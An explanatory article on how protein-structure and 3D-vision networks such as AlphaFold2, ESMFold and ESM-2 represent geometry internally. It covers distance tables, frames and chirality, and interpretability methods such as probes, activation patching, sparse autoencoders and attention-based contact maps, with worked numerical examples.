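# How deep networks encode three-dimensional geometry in learned internal representations

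## Ways to write down a three-dimensional shape

Some neural networks compute three-dimensional shape from inputs that do not state it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), by Jumper, Evans and colleagues, introduced AlphaFold2, which takes a protein's sequence and those of its evolutionary relatives and returns a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen. The network in *DUSt3R* (2023), by Wang, Leroy and colleagues, takes two ordinary photographs of a scene and returns a point in space for each pixel. Each network computes many layers of intermediate numbers between input and output, called its internal representations, and at some point those numbers come to determine a shape. Researchers want to know how the numbers encode the shape and whether the network uses that encoding.

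Looking for a shape among millions of numbers requires some idea of how numbers can describe one. The several formats in use behave differently when the object turns or moves. One of the most natural, a table of distances between points, is identical for an object and its mirror image.

### Protein chains and layered networks

Cells build proteins by linking amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds, end to end in a chain. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Every residue adds the same three atoms to the chain's backbone: a nitrogen (N), a central carbon (Cα) and a second carbon (C). A side chain, different for each kind of amino acid, is attached to the Cα. In many proteins, the chain then folds into one compact shape. Biologists measure that shape in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring Cα atoms are about 3.8 Å apart, and two residues usually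 count as in contact when they are within 8 Å of each other.

Two local patterns recur in almost every protein. In an alpha helix, the chain coils like a right-handed screw with 3.6 residues per turn, and hydrogen bonds link each residue to the one four places earlier. In a beta strand, the chain runs nearly straight for about three to ten residues. Strands line up side by side into sheets, where neighboring strands run either in the same direction (parallel) or in opposite directions (antiparallel). The simplest antiparallel arrangement is the hairpin, in which a loop of two to five residues joins two consecutive strands so that the second runs back alongside the first.

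A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which combines numbers using adjustable weights and passes the results on. Training changes the weights until the outputs come close to known answers, and after that the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute for one input, so they differ between proteins or photographs. Networks usually keep them in vectors, one for each element of the input, such as a residue or a small patch of an image. AlphaFold2 also keeps one vector for every ordered pair of residues. Experimenters can read activations and overwrite them. For example, *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) copies activations from a protein with a hairpin into the network's run on another protein and checks whether a hairpin forms there.

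### Coordinates, distances and frames

The simplest format is a list of coordinates, three numbers per point. For a protein, the points are often just the Cα atoms, which are enough to trace the chain. But coordinates depend on the choice of origin and axes. Rotating the protein by R and then shifting it by s moves each position x_i to Rx_i + s, which can change all the numbers but leaves the shape the same.

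A table of the distance d_ij between every two points does not have this problem, since distances stay the same however the object turns or moves, though they do grow in proportion to its size. *CoMOGrad and PHOG* (2014) treats a protein's Cα distance table as a greyscale picture with short distances dark. Helices and parallel sheets then appear as dark lines parallel to the main diagonal, and antiparallel sheets as dark lines at right angles to it. The antiparallel lines appear because the numbers of facing residues have a constant sum. In a hairpin whose strands run from residue 10 to 14 and from 17 to 21, for example, residue 14 faces 17, 13 faces 18 and 12 faces 19, so each pair adds up to 31. In a helix, each residue lies about 6 Å from the one four places further on, compared with about 13 Å in a strand, which thickens the dark band beside the diagonal.

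A contact map replaces the distance between each pair of residues with a yes or a no, according to whether they are in contact. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes AlphaFold2's pair representation as a generalised contact map that has a vector of features for each pair instead of a yes or no.

A frame combines a position with an orientation, given by three axes. It is equivalent to a translation and a rotation. A residue has a natural frame because its N, Cα and C atoms form a nearly rigid triangle. The origin is at Cα, and the first axis points towards C. The second axis lies in the plane of the triangle, perpendicular to the first and on the side of N. The third is the cross product of the first and second. AlphaFold2's structure module, which produces atomic coordinates, stores the backbone as one such frame per residue. Jumper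 and colleagues call this a "residue gas" because each triangle can move independently of its neighbours. At the start, all the triangles are at the origin with the same orientation.

Rotating an object by R and shifting it by s changes each residue's frame from (R_i, t_i) to (RR_i, Rt_i + s), but the relation between two frames stays the same. The position of residue j along the axes of residue i is R_iᵀ(t_j − t_i), and the orientation of j relative to i is R_iᵀR_j. R cancels in both expressions. Unlike a distance, this relation depends on the order of the two residues. For example, j may lie straight ahead along the axes of i while i lies to the left along the axes of j. A pair representation can store the relation in both directions because it has separate entries z_ij and z_ji.

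### Depth maps and point maps

Work on photographs uses formats tied to pixels. A depth map stores one number per pixel, the depth of the visible surface along the camera's viewing axis. A point map stores three, the coordinates of the scene point that the pixel shows. Converting a depth map to a point map requires the camera's intrinsics, mainly its focal length and image centre, which form a 3×3 matrix K. Wang and colleagues write the conversion as X_ij = K⁻¹[iD_ij, jD_ij, D_ij]ᵀ, where D_ij is the depth at pixel (i, j). If the focal length is 500 pixels, a pixel 100 places to the right of the image centre with a depth of 5 metres shows a point 100 × 5 / 500 = 1 metre to the right of the viewing axis.

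Both formats cover only surfaces that the camera can see, and their values depend on the camera's position and orientation relative to the object. The values change if the object turns while the camera stays still, but not if the object and camera move together rigidly. With two cameras, the points can be expressed in either camera's axes, and DUSt3R uses the first camera's axes for both of its point maps. Photographs also do not determine overall size, because a doll's house close up and a real house far away can produce the same picture. DUSt3R therefore predicts points only up to an unknown scale factor. Before comparing the predicted and true points, its training loss divides each set by its own average distance from the origin.

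For n elements, or an image of P pixels seen by a camera that stays put, the formats compare as follows.

| Format | How many numbers | If the object shifts | If the object turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 3n | change | change |
| Pairwise distances | n(n − 1)/2 | same | same |
| Frames | 6n | positions change, orientations do not | change |
| Relative frames, one per ordered pair | 6n(n − 1) | same | same |
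| Depth map | P | change | change |
| Point map | 3P | change | change |

### From distances back to coordinates

A distance table contains no positions, yet it determines them almost completely. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, a tutorial for engineers, give a short route from one to the other. Choose one point, call it point 0, and place it at the origin. For two other points i and j, expanding the square of their distance gives

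d_ij² = |x_i|² + |x_j|² − 2 x_i·x_j

where x_i·x_j is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Because point 0 lies at the origin, the length |x_i| is simply d_0i, which the table already contains. Rearranging gives

G_ij = x_i·x_j = (d_0i² + d_0j² − d_ij²)/2

so distances alone yield the whole matrix G of dot products, which mathematicians call the Gram matrix.

In one example, points 0 to 3 are at (0,0,0), (3,0,0), (0,4,0) and (0,0,12). The distances from point 0 to the others are 3, 4 and 12. The squared distances among the other points are 9 + 16 = 25 between points 1 and 2, 9 + 144 = 153 between points 1 and 3, and 16 + 144 = 160 between points 2 and 3. G can be computed from these distances alone. Its diagonal entries are 9, 16 and 144. Off the diagonal, G_12 = (9 + 16 − 25)/2 = 0, and the other entries are 0 by the same calculation. Because G is diagonal, points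 1 to 3 lie in perpendicular directions from point 0, and the square roots of the diagonal entries give back the coordinates 3, 4 and 12.

G is usually not diagonal, but an eigenvalue decomposition finds perpendicular axes in which it is. The decomposition is G = UΛUᵀ, where Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, and the coordinates of the points are the columns of Λ^½Uᵀ. The rank of G, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, equals the dimension of the space that the points fill, as *Metric Testing* (2026) also states. It is three for a solid arrangement and two for points in a plane. The axes are arbitrary because the table does not contain the object's absolute position or orientation.

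The method tolerates a lot of error. Dokmanić and colleagues applied a variant of it to the train times between five Swiss cities, treating minutes as distances. The times ranged from 33 minutes between Lausanne and Geneva to 158 minutes between Geneva and Zürich. After they rotated and rescaled the result, it matched the real map remarkably well, even though Swiss railways do not run straight and trains differ in speed. They concede that the example is anecdotal.

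### Mirror images

If the last of the four points moves from (0,0,12) to (0,0,−12), its distance from the origin is still 12, and its squared distances from points 1 and 2 are still 153 and 160. The distance table is unchanged, and so are G and anything computed from G. But no rotation carries the first arrangement onto the second with the labels in place. The two are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and chemists call this property chirality.

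The square root leaves the sign undetermined, since 144 has two roots, 12 and −12. Choosing the other root along two axes rotates the object by half a turn. Choosing it along one axis, or along all three, produces the mirror image. A complete distance table therefore determines the shape except for whether the whole object is mirrored.

Handedness matters in proteins, because natural helices are right-handed and a mirrored protein would be a different molecule. Methods that rebuild proteins from distances must get the handedness from other information. *A new method for protein structure reconstruction from NOESY distances* (2018), which uses distances measured by magnetic resonance, first builds a structure and then counts its positive and negative φ angles, the twists of the backbone about the bonds between N and Cα. Most of these angles are negative in natural proteins, and a reflection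 reverses their sign, so if most are positive, the method flips the x-coordinate of every atom. *Recovery of Protein Structure from Contact Maps* refines both the reconstructed chain and its mirror image, and usually only one of them settles quickly into the handedness of real proteins.

The same limit applies to networks. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) points out that any function whose inputs are distances and angles between atoms must give the same output for a molecule and its mirror image. Training cannot fix this, because the inputs are identical. The φ angle can distinguish the two because it has a sign, which an ordinary angle between two directions lacks. Some standard tools for comparing shapes also fail to distinguish mirror images, as *Beyond Procrustes distances* (2026) notes, so a study that scores reconstructed shapes with them could miss that a result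 is mirrored.

Frames preserve a shape's handedness. In the four-point example, a frame at point 0 can have its first axis towards point 1 and its second towards point 2, so the right-hand rule makes the third axis (0,0,1). The reflection does not move these three points, so the frame stays the same, but the last point's coordinate along the third axis changes from 12 to −12. *On diffusion posterior sampling via sequential Monte Carlo for zero-shot scaffolding* (2024) gives the corresponding algebra for a whole protein. Reversing the sign of every Cα coordinate reverses the first two axes of each residue's frame but not the third, so the orientation of one residue relative to another generally changes, whereas rotating the protein leaves that relative orientation unchanged.

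AlphaFold2 learns handedness through its frames. Its main training loss aligns the predicted structure with the true one on a single residue's frame, measures how far the atoms are from their true positions, and repeats this for the other frames. Jumper and colleagues identify this loss as the main source of handedness in the network, which a loss on distances alone could not have supplied.

More recent predictors still get the handedness of some small molecules wrong. Goddard and Croll (2026) reported that more than half of the small molecules predicted by AlphaFold 3, OpenFold 3 and Boltz 2 had handedness or chemical bonds that did not match the input. These models predict proteins together with the small molecules that bind to them. The figure combines both kinds of error, so it does not show how often handedness alone is wrong, or why.

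### How many numbers a shape needs

The shape of n points has 3n − 6 degrees of freedom, which is three coordinates per point minus three for the object's position and three for its orientation. There are n(n − 1)/2 distances between pairs of points. Four points have six degrees of freedom and six distances. Five points have nine degrees of freedom and ten distances, so fixing nine of the distances leaves at most two possible values for the tenth. With 100 points there are 294 degrees of freedom and 4,950 distances, so 4,950 numbers chosen at random would almost certainly not be the distances of any possible object.

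A table of distances can satisfy the triangle inequality and still not describe a possible shape. Jumper and colleagues mention this inequality, which forbids any side of a triangle to be longer than the other two together, as one of many constraints on a pairwise description of a protein. Suppose three points are at distance 1 from one another and a fourth is at distance 0.55 from each. Every triangle satisfies the inequality, since 0.55 + 0.55 exceeds 1. But no point can be that close to all three corners, because even the centre of the triangle is 0.577 from each. With the fourth point as origin, the eigenvalues of G are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.0925. Calculating the coordinates requires the square roots of these eigenvalues, and the negative one has no real square root.

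That calculation works as a general test. *Molecule3D* (2021), a benchmark for predicting molecular shapes, accepts a predicted distance table as three-dimensional only if no eigenvalue is negative and at most three are positive. Another version of the test looks only at small groups of points. According to a theorem in *Euclidean distance geometry and applications* (2012), a table fits in three dimensions and no fewer exactly when some four of the points form a tetrahedron with nonzero volume, and every group of five or six points that includes those four has zero volume in the higher dimensions it could otherwise fill.

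A network that outputs distances one by one is not guaranteed to pass these tests. *Generating valid Euclidean distance matrices* (2019) guarantees that some set of points fits the table. Its network outputs an arbitrary symmetric matrix, and a further step turns this into a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, which is a Gram matrix from which the distances are computed. AlphaFold2's pair representation has no such guarantee. Some of its layers update each pair of residues using a third residue, which encourages consistency but does not enforce it.

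The pair representation is also far larger than any distance table. *Sequence-based virtual screening using transformers*, which extracts AlphaFold2's activations for use in drug discovery, lists 128 channels (numbers) for each pair of residues and 384 for each single residue. For a protein of 500 residues, the pair representation holds 500 × 500 × 128 = 32 million numbers. The same protein has 1,500 Cα coordinates and 124,750 distances between Cα atoms. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Structure, Not Sequence* that ESMFold, which predicts structure from one sequence without its relatives, also has 128 channels per pair but 1,024 per residue. Its single representation holds 512,000 numbers for this protein, about 340 times as many as the coordinate list.

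The single representation could store every coordinate many times over, so if a representation turns out not to contain a shape, lack of space cannot be the reason. The pair representation in AlphaFold2 takes memory that grows roughly with the square of the chain length, but it can hold information that a list of coordinates cannot. AlphaFold2 uses its final pair representation to compute a distogram, which gives, for every pair of residues, a probability for each of a series of distance ranges. If two residues touch in one form of a protein and are far apart in another, their distribution can have two peaks, say at 6 Å and 15 Å, whereas a single set of coordinates can give only one distance.

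## How geometry is looked for inside a network

A pair representation holds 128 unlabeled numbers for each pair of residues. To find out whether these numbers contain the distance between the two residues, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a known property from activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers can also change the activations and observe the output, split activations into simpler parts, or compare the activations of two networks. Each method can give a positive result for an uninteresting reason.

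### Probes and their scores

A linear probe for distance has the form

d̂_ij = w·z_ij + b

where z_ij is the pair vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number and d̂_ij is the predicted distance. The researcher runs proteins of known structure through the network, saves z_ij at one layer, and chooses the w and b that make the squared errors smallest. *Two Stages of Folding* fits a separate probe of this kind to Cα distances at every block of each network it studies.

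When a representation has one vector per residue, a probe for the distance between residues i and j must take two vectors, s_i and s_j. Liu and colleagues give their probe both vectors and their element-by-element product. The product matters because the squared distance between positions x_i and x_j contains the term x_i·x_j, which no weighted sum of s_i and s_j can produce.

The usual score for a predicted distance is

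R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)²

where d̄ is the mean of the true distances. Suppose the true distances are 6, 10, 14 and 18 Å and the probe predicts 7, 9, 15 and 17. The squared errors add up to 4, the squared deviations from the mean of 12 add up to 80, and R² is 0.95. A probe that always answers 12 gets 0. One that gives the right values in reverse order gets −3, so a negative R² means that the mean would have been a better guess.

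For a yes-or-no property such as contact, many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen contact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-contact. If two contacts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-contacts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the contact scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.83. Most residue pairs in a large protein are not in contact, so a classifier that labels every pair a non-contact has high accuracy, but its AUROC is only 0.5, the same as random guessing.

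### When the probe does the work

A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has one or more hidden layers between the activations and its output. It can find properties that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute those properties itself. For example, if a representation held the coordinates of two residues, a linear probe could not compute the distance between them, because that requires squares and a square root, but an MLP could learn to approximate the formula. The MLP's success would show that the activations determine the distance, not that the network had calculated it. In the extreme case, a large enough probe on the amino-acid sequence alone would itself be a structure predictor.

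In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could only learn the tags by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored only slightly higher on the real task (97.3%) but much higher on the control (92.8%), which reduced its selectivity to 4.5 points.

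*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights, although it should not depend on the network if the control measures only the probe. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on the same activations than for comparing two networks. It remains in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the check on whether high accuracy reflects the activations or the probe.

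In proteins, the type of amino acid is the easiest thing to memorise. Liu and colleagues control for this by scoring a detector only among residues of the same amino acid in the same protein. One detector of residues with attached sugars had an AUROC of 0.950 over all residues but 0.563 under this control, because it had mostly picked out asparagine, the amino acid that these sugars attach to.

### Shuffled labels, baselines and splits

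For a continuous quantity, the simplest control is to shuffle the true values and train the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which looks for geography in language models, does this ten times, averages the control error, and reports 1 − (probe error / control error). This score is close to R² if the errors are squared and the probe learns nothing from the shuffled values.

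Shuffling distances among all residue pairs destroys too much structure, because it also removes the link between distance in space and distance along the chain. A probe that uses only chain distance will therefore still beat the control. Exchanging whole distance tables between proteins of equal length would keep that link. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does the equivalent for strings of symbols by exchanging whole label sequences between inputs, so that a control probe can still learn what is typical at each position. On a task with two answers, its control probes scored between 0.4980 and 0.5020, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

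Chain distance is the obvious baseline for proteins because it is available to a network before any folding. Neighbouring Cα atoms are about 3.8 Å apart, so residues n steps apart along the chain cannot be much further than 3.8n Å from each other. This limit is a good prediction for nearby residues but almost useless for residues 100 steps apart, which may touch or lie at opposite ends of the protein. Across 60,000 pairs from 500 proteins, Liu and colleagues got an R² of only 0.03 from a linear fit to chain distance alone, though a curve that levels off might do better. *Two Stages of Folding* also reports low scores for distance probes in all three networks at the first block, where the pair representation mainly encodes chain positions. The baseline's score thus depends heavily on the mix of pairs, and a test set full of close neighbours makes any probe look good. Scoring each range of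 chain distance separately removes this effect.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such baselines into a scale. The floor is the R² that a stated set of simple inputs achieves, and the ceiling is the best R² that the full input allows. The adjusted score is

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Rescaling an R² of 0.6 between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1 gives 0.2. If the floor is 0.03 instead, an R² of 0.9 hardly changes.

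Garg applied the scale to published probes that read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2, a language model. For places around the world, fragments of the names' spelling alone predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.61, and the probes covered 63 to 77% of the remaining range above that score. For places within New York City, the spelling reached 0.33, while the probes reached 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger. The probes' New York scores are not evidence that the model has a map of the city, because place names there often include a borough or a number. A weakness of the method is that the floor depends on which simple inputs are chosen, and a richer set could raise it.

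How researchers split the data also matters, because pairs from one protein resemble one another, as do photographs of one room. A random split therefore puts near-copies of the training examples into the test set. Splitting by whole protein or whole scene prevents this. Liu and colleagues at first seemed able to predict how mutations change a protein's stability, but AUROC fell to 0.55 when no protein appeared in both the training and test sets. Related proteins can leak information too, so *Two Stages of Folding* limits how similar its hairpin proteins' sequences may be to others in the data.

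Probe results can also be compared with those from a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through an untrained language model, and a simple probe on the activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Random layers transform their input but preserve information about it, so a probe result is evidence about training only if it clearly exceeds the result on an untrained copy of the network.

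A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails to find a property, this shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer.

### Changing activations to test what the network uses

A network may contain information that it never uses. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, both equal to a distance, and later layers use only the first. A probe can predict the distance from the second number with an R² of 1, yet changing that number has no effect on the output. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations that encode it and check whether the output changes.

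In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on a donor input, saves its activations at one layer, and writes them over the corresponding activations while the network processes a target input. *Two Stages of Folding* does this with regions of 15 to 20 residues, one containing a hairpin and the other a pair of helices. It turns off recycling, which feeds the model's output back in for another pass, so the patched activations go through the network only once. For the pair representation, the experimenter must decide whether to replace only pairs with both residues inside the region or also pairs with one residue outside. A standard program, DSSP, then identifies helices and strands in the predicted coordinates.

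If the hairpin appears, the copied numbers were enough to cause it at that layer. The experiment does not show which property mattered, because a patch copies everything the donor's activations contain. It also helps to know whether the patch survives later layers. The same study tracks this with

α = (z_p − z_t)·(z_d − z_t) / |z_d − z_t|²

where z_t, z_d and z_p are the representations of the target, the donor and the patched run. A value of 0 means no movement towards the donor, and a patch that fully persists gives 1.

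Ablation instead removes something, for example by setting a component to zero or blocking the path between two representations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes amnesic probing as removing the information associated with one property and measuring the effect on behaviour. If the output changes more than it would after an equally large but irrelevant control change, the network relied on what was removed. The result can depend on the choice of control. When Liu and colleagues removed one feature from ESMFold's activations, a later feature changed 56.6 times as much as it did after a control change of equal size. The ratio was 1.42 when the control change also had an equally large component along the direction the later feature responds to.

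If the output does not change, a redundant path may have compensated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such redundancy as a basic obstacle to causal explanations of networks. In the two-number example, deleting one copy of the distance leaves the other for a new probe to find. *Refit the Probe* states the conclusion in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

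Steering is more specific than patching because it moves activations along one chosen direction. For a linear distance probe, the natural choice is the probe's weight vector w. Replacing z_ij with z_ij − αw/|w| lowers the probe's predicted distance by α|w|. If the residues then move closer together in the output, later layers respond to the direction that the probe found.

But those layers learned only from activations that occur in ordinary runs, so training did not constrain how they respond to others. A strong push can change the output just by making the network malfunction. To steer distance, *Two Stages of Folding* sets α to 20 standard deviations of the pair vectors' spread along ŵ, whereas almost every value in a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean. According to the paper, its interventions can produce structures with clashing atoms or broken chains.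 Several weaker pushes give better evidence than one strong push, especially if the effect grows steadily with the size of α and reverses when α changes sign. Patching uses values from a real run, but it combines parts of two proteins in a way that no ordinary input would, and it may activate a normally inactive pathway.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering require a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches for recurring patterns and leaves their interpretation until later. It rewrites each activation x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the TopK version that Liu and colleagues use, the encoder and decoder are

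f = TopK(ReLU(xW_enc + b_enc))

x̂ = fW_dec + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, the values (0.2, 3, 0, 1.1) become (0, 3, 0, 1.1). Each row of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂, and training minimises |x − x̂|². Liu and colleagues set k to 16 and used 8,192 features for ESMFold's single representation and 4,096 for its pair representation.

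Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction x̂ matches the original activation x. It is R² applied to whole vectors, 1 − Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − x̄|², where x̄ is the mean activation. At five depths of ESMFold's single representation, Liu and colleagues report values from 0.86 to 0.90 with 16 active features and from 0.97 to 0.99 with 128. They chose 16 because sparser codes are easier to interpret. The unexplained part could include information that matters to the network, because explained variance gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little.

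Thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so Liu and colleagues gave a language model a summary of each feature's strongest activations and asked for a label of two to five words. They tested the labels against measurements left out of the prompt. One was purity, the degree to which a feature responds to a single kind of amino acid. Purity predicted, with an AUROC of 0.85, whether the label called the feature an amino-acid detector. However, the prompt listed ten example residues and their kinds, so the language model could estimate purity from these. The test shows that the labels match the examples, but not that they describe what a feature does at weaker activations, which the prompt did not include.

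The prompt used to label features also affects the results. Liu and colleagues used a different prompt for each of the two representations, then swapped the prompts. For the single representation, the share of geometric labels fell from 57% to 32%, though the first figure covers 3,498 features and the second covers 662. Tests that don't depend on the prompt's wording are stronger, such as using real coordinates to check whether features labelled as strand pairing predict which strands pair.

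*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found readable features in transformers with random weights, so finding such features is not enough to show that training produced them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not consistently outperform simple linear methods on probing tasks. SAEs are most useful for suggesting properties that nobody thought to probe, which researchers can then test by other means.

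### Comparing two networks

Two networks can hold the same geometry in different channels, so comparing them number by number is useless. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of their activations. Let X and Y be tables with one row per example, such as the same residue pair in both networks, and one column per channel. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

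where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating the activations or scaling them all equally does not change it.

Suppose the first network gives four examples the activations (2,0), (−2,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). If the second network gives the same points turned by 90 degrees, CKA is 1. If the second network instead stretches the second channel by a factor of 4, giving (2,0), (−2,0), (0,4) and (0,−4), then XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are diagonal, with entries 8 and 2, 8 and 32, and 8 and 8. CKA is then 128/272, or 0.47. A low CKA therefore does not show that two networks contain different information, since these two contain the same information and a linear probe would work equally well on either.

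Whitened Procrustes alignment removes such stretching first. With Σ_X and Σ_Y as the covariance matrices of the two tables, whitening computes X̃ = XΣ_X^(−½) and Ỹ = YΣ_Y^(−½), which gives every direction the same variance. The method then finds the matrix R that minimises ‖X̃R − Ỹ‖² subject to RᵀR = I, so R can only rotate or reflect. These are reflections of activation space and have nothing to do with a protein's handedness. The full map from the first network to the second is

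P = Σ_X^(−½) R Σ_Y^(½)

In the stretched example, whitening sends both sets of points to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). They already coincide, so R is the identity and P multiplies the second channel by 4, which recovers the second network's activations exactly.

Real networks never match perfectly, so researchers fit P on some examples and report R² on others. They also need a control in which the rows are shuffled so that they no longer correspond. In *Two Stages of Folding*, less constrained linear maps reached an R² of 0.1 to 0.25 even on shuffled rows. Whitened Procrustes scored about −1, although the paper elsewhere reports a score near zero for the same control. A score of −1 makes sense because the map cannot shrink its predictions towards the mean, so unrelated predictions with the same variance as the target have twice the squared error of predicting the mean.

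Two networks' activations can still match well for a trivial reason, such as both encoding chain position. *Two Stages of Folding* suggests this may explain why a few early blocks align slightly. A stricter test is to translate one network's activations with the map P, patch them into the other network, and check whether they have the expected effect.

### When training already rewards the readout

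Some networks learn to produce the very quantity that the probe looks for. Liu and colleagues note that ESMFold's training includes extra losses on readouts from the trunk, the stack of blocks that refines the single and pair representations. AlphaFold2 likewise computes its distogram from the final pair representation. Suppose such a readout is a single linear layer that gives each distance range a score w_k·z_ij + c_k, followed by a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Then for any two ranges,

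log(p_near / p_far) = (w_near − w_far)·z_ij + (c_near − c_far)

The right-hand side is a linear probe. Because training has already shaped z_ij so that a weighted sum of its entries separates near pairs from far ones, a linear distance probe at that layer should succeed. Its success would confirm that training worked, but not that the network discovered distance as a useful intermediate step.

A probe's success on earlier blocks is more informative, because those blocks have no readout of their own. But each block of the trunk adds its update to the existing z_ij instead of replacing it, so the direction that the final readout uses can hold a rough estimate many blocks earlier. Probes can still show where in the trunk that estimate forms, and patching and steering can show whether the structure module depends on it. A protein language model differs because it is trained only to guess hidden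 amino acids, and its training contains no distances.

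## Protein language models: contacts learned from sequences alone

ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, the adjustable weights of a network. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* puts its training data at roughly 65 million distinct sequences. During training, a program hides some residues of each sequence, 15% of them according to *‘Bingo’*, a method that uses ESM-2 to find essential genes. The network then gives a probability to each of the twenty amino acids at every hidden position. The loss is

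−Σ log p(x_i | visible residues)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions and x_i is the amino acid that really stands there. A network that gives every amino acid a probability of 1/20 has a loss of 3.0 per hidden residue. If it gives the right one a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

The model can lower its loss a little by learning how common each amino acid is. To lower it further, the model has to use information from the visible residues, and the most informative ones can be far away along the chain.

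### Why residues in contact mutate together

Suppose that a positively charged lysine (K) touches a negatively charged glutamate (E). A mutation that turns the glutamate into lysine puts two positive charges side by side and may make the protein unstable. A second mutation that turns the original lysine into glutamate restores the attraction. Natural selection tends to remove the unstable intermediates, so related proteins mostly have K at one of these positions and E at the other, in either order.

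Here is a toy alignment of eight related sequences, in which columns 1 and 4 are the two positions in contact.

| Sequence | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | A | G | E |
| 2 | K | S | G | E |
| 3 | K | A | G | E |
| 4 | K | S | G | E |
| 5 | E | A | G | K |
| 6 | E | S | G | K |
| 7 | E | A | G | K |
| 8 | E | S | G | K |

Half the sequences have K in column 1 and half have E in column 4. If the columns were independent, the two would occur together in a quarter of the sequences. They occur together in half, so their covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. K in column 1 and A in column 2 occur together in a quarter, so their covariance is 0. Column 3 never changes, so it can't co-vary with anything, even if its glycine touches another residue in all eight proteins.

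Using this pattern lowers a network's loss in masked training. When column 4 is hidden, a network that uses only the amino acid frequencies in that column must split its probability evenly between K and E, for a loss of 0.69. A network that also uses column 1 can assign probability 1 to the correct amino acid, for a loss of 0.

Columns can also co-vary when their residues don't touch. The first four sequences may descend from one ancestor and the last four from another, in which case all eight rows record only one event in which both columns changed, and that may have been chance. Also, if residue a touches b, and b touches c, then a and c co-vary although they may be far apart. Inverting the correlation matrix separates the direct links from the indirect one. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 for each touching pair and 0.25 for a and c, the inverse has entries of −0.67 for the touching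 pairs and 0 for a and c.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, use an inverse covariance of this kind as their baseline. For every two columns it gives a 20 × 20 table of couplings, one for each combination of amino acids. The square root of the sum of the squared entries reduces the table to one number, m_ij. A final step, the average product correction, subtracts

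(Σ_k m_ik)(Σ_k m_kj) / Σ_kl m_kl

from m_ij, which lowers the score of positions that seem to be coupled to everything.

### Contacts in attention maps

ESM-2 is a transformer, a network whose elements exchange information through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each residue i, a head computes weights a_ij that sum to 1 over all residues j, and uses them to mix information from those residues into the vector of residue i. ESM-2 stores only one vector per residue, but each head's weights form a table with one number for every ordered pair of residues, the same shape as a contact map.

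In 2021, Vig, Madani and colleagues, in *BERTology Meets Biology*, and Rao, Meier and colleagues, in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, reported that attention does pick out contacts. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, cite both as early evidence that training on sequences alone yields structural information. Rao and colleagues' method is a logistic regression over the heads:

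log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = β_0 + Σ_h β_h a_ij^(h)

Here p_ij is the predicted probability that i and j are in contact, a_ij^(h) is the attention weight from head h, and the β values are the same for all pairs in all proteins.

Fitting the regression weights takes very few known structures. In the slides *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo describes a recent use of the method with 20 training proteins and 20,775 test proteins. The largest network in that work, the 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC, has 80 layers of 40 heads according to Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, so a regression over all the heads has 3,201 parameters. Twenty 200-residue proteins contain 398,000 residue pairs in total, which is plenty for fitting weights to tables that already resemble contact maps but hardly enough for learning from scratch how proteins fold. Most of the information about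 contacts must therefore come from the language model.

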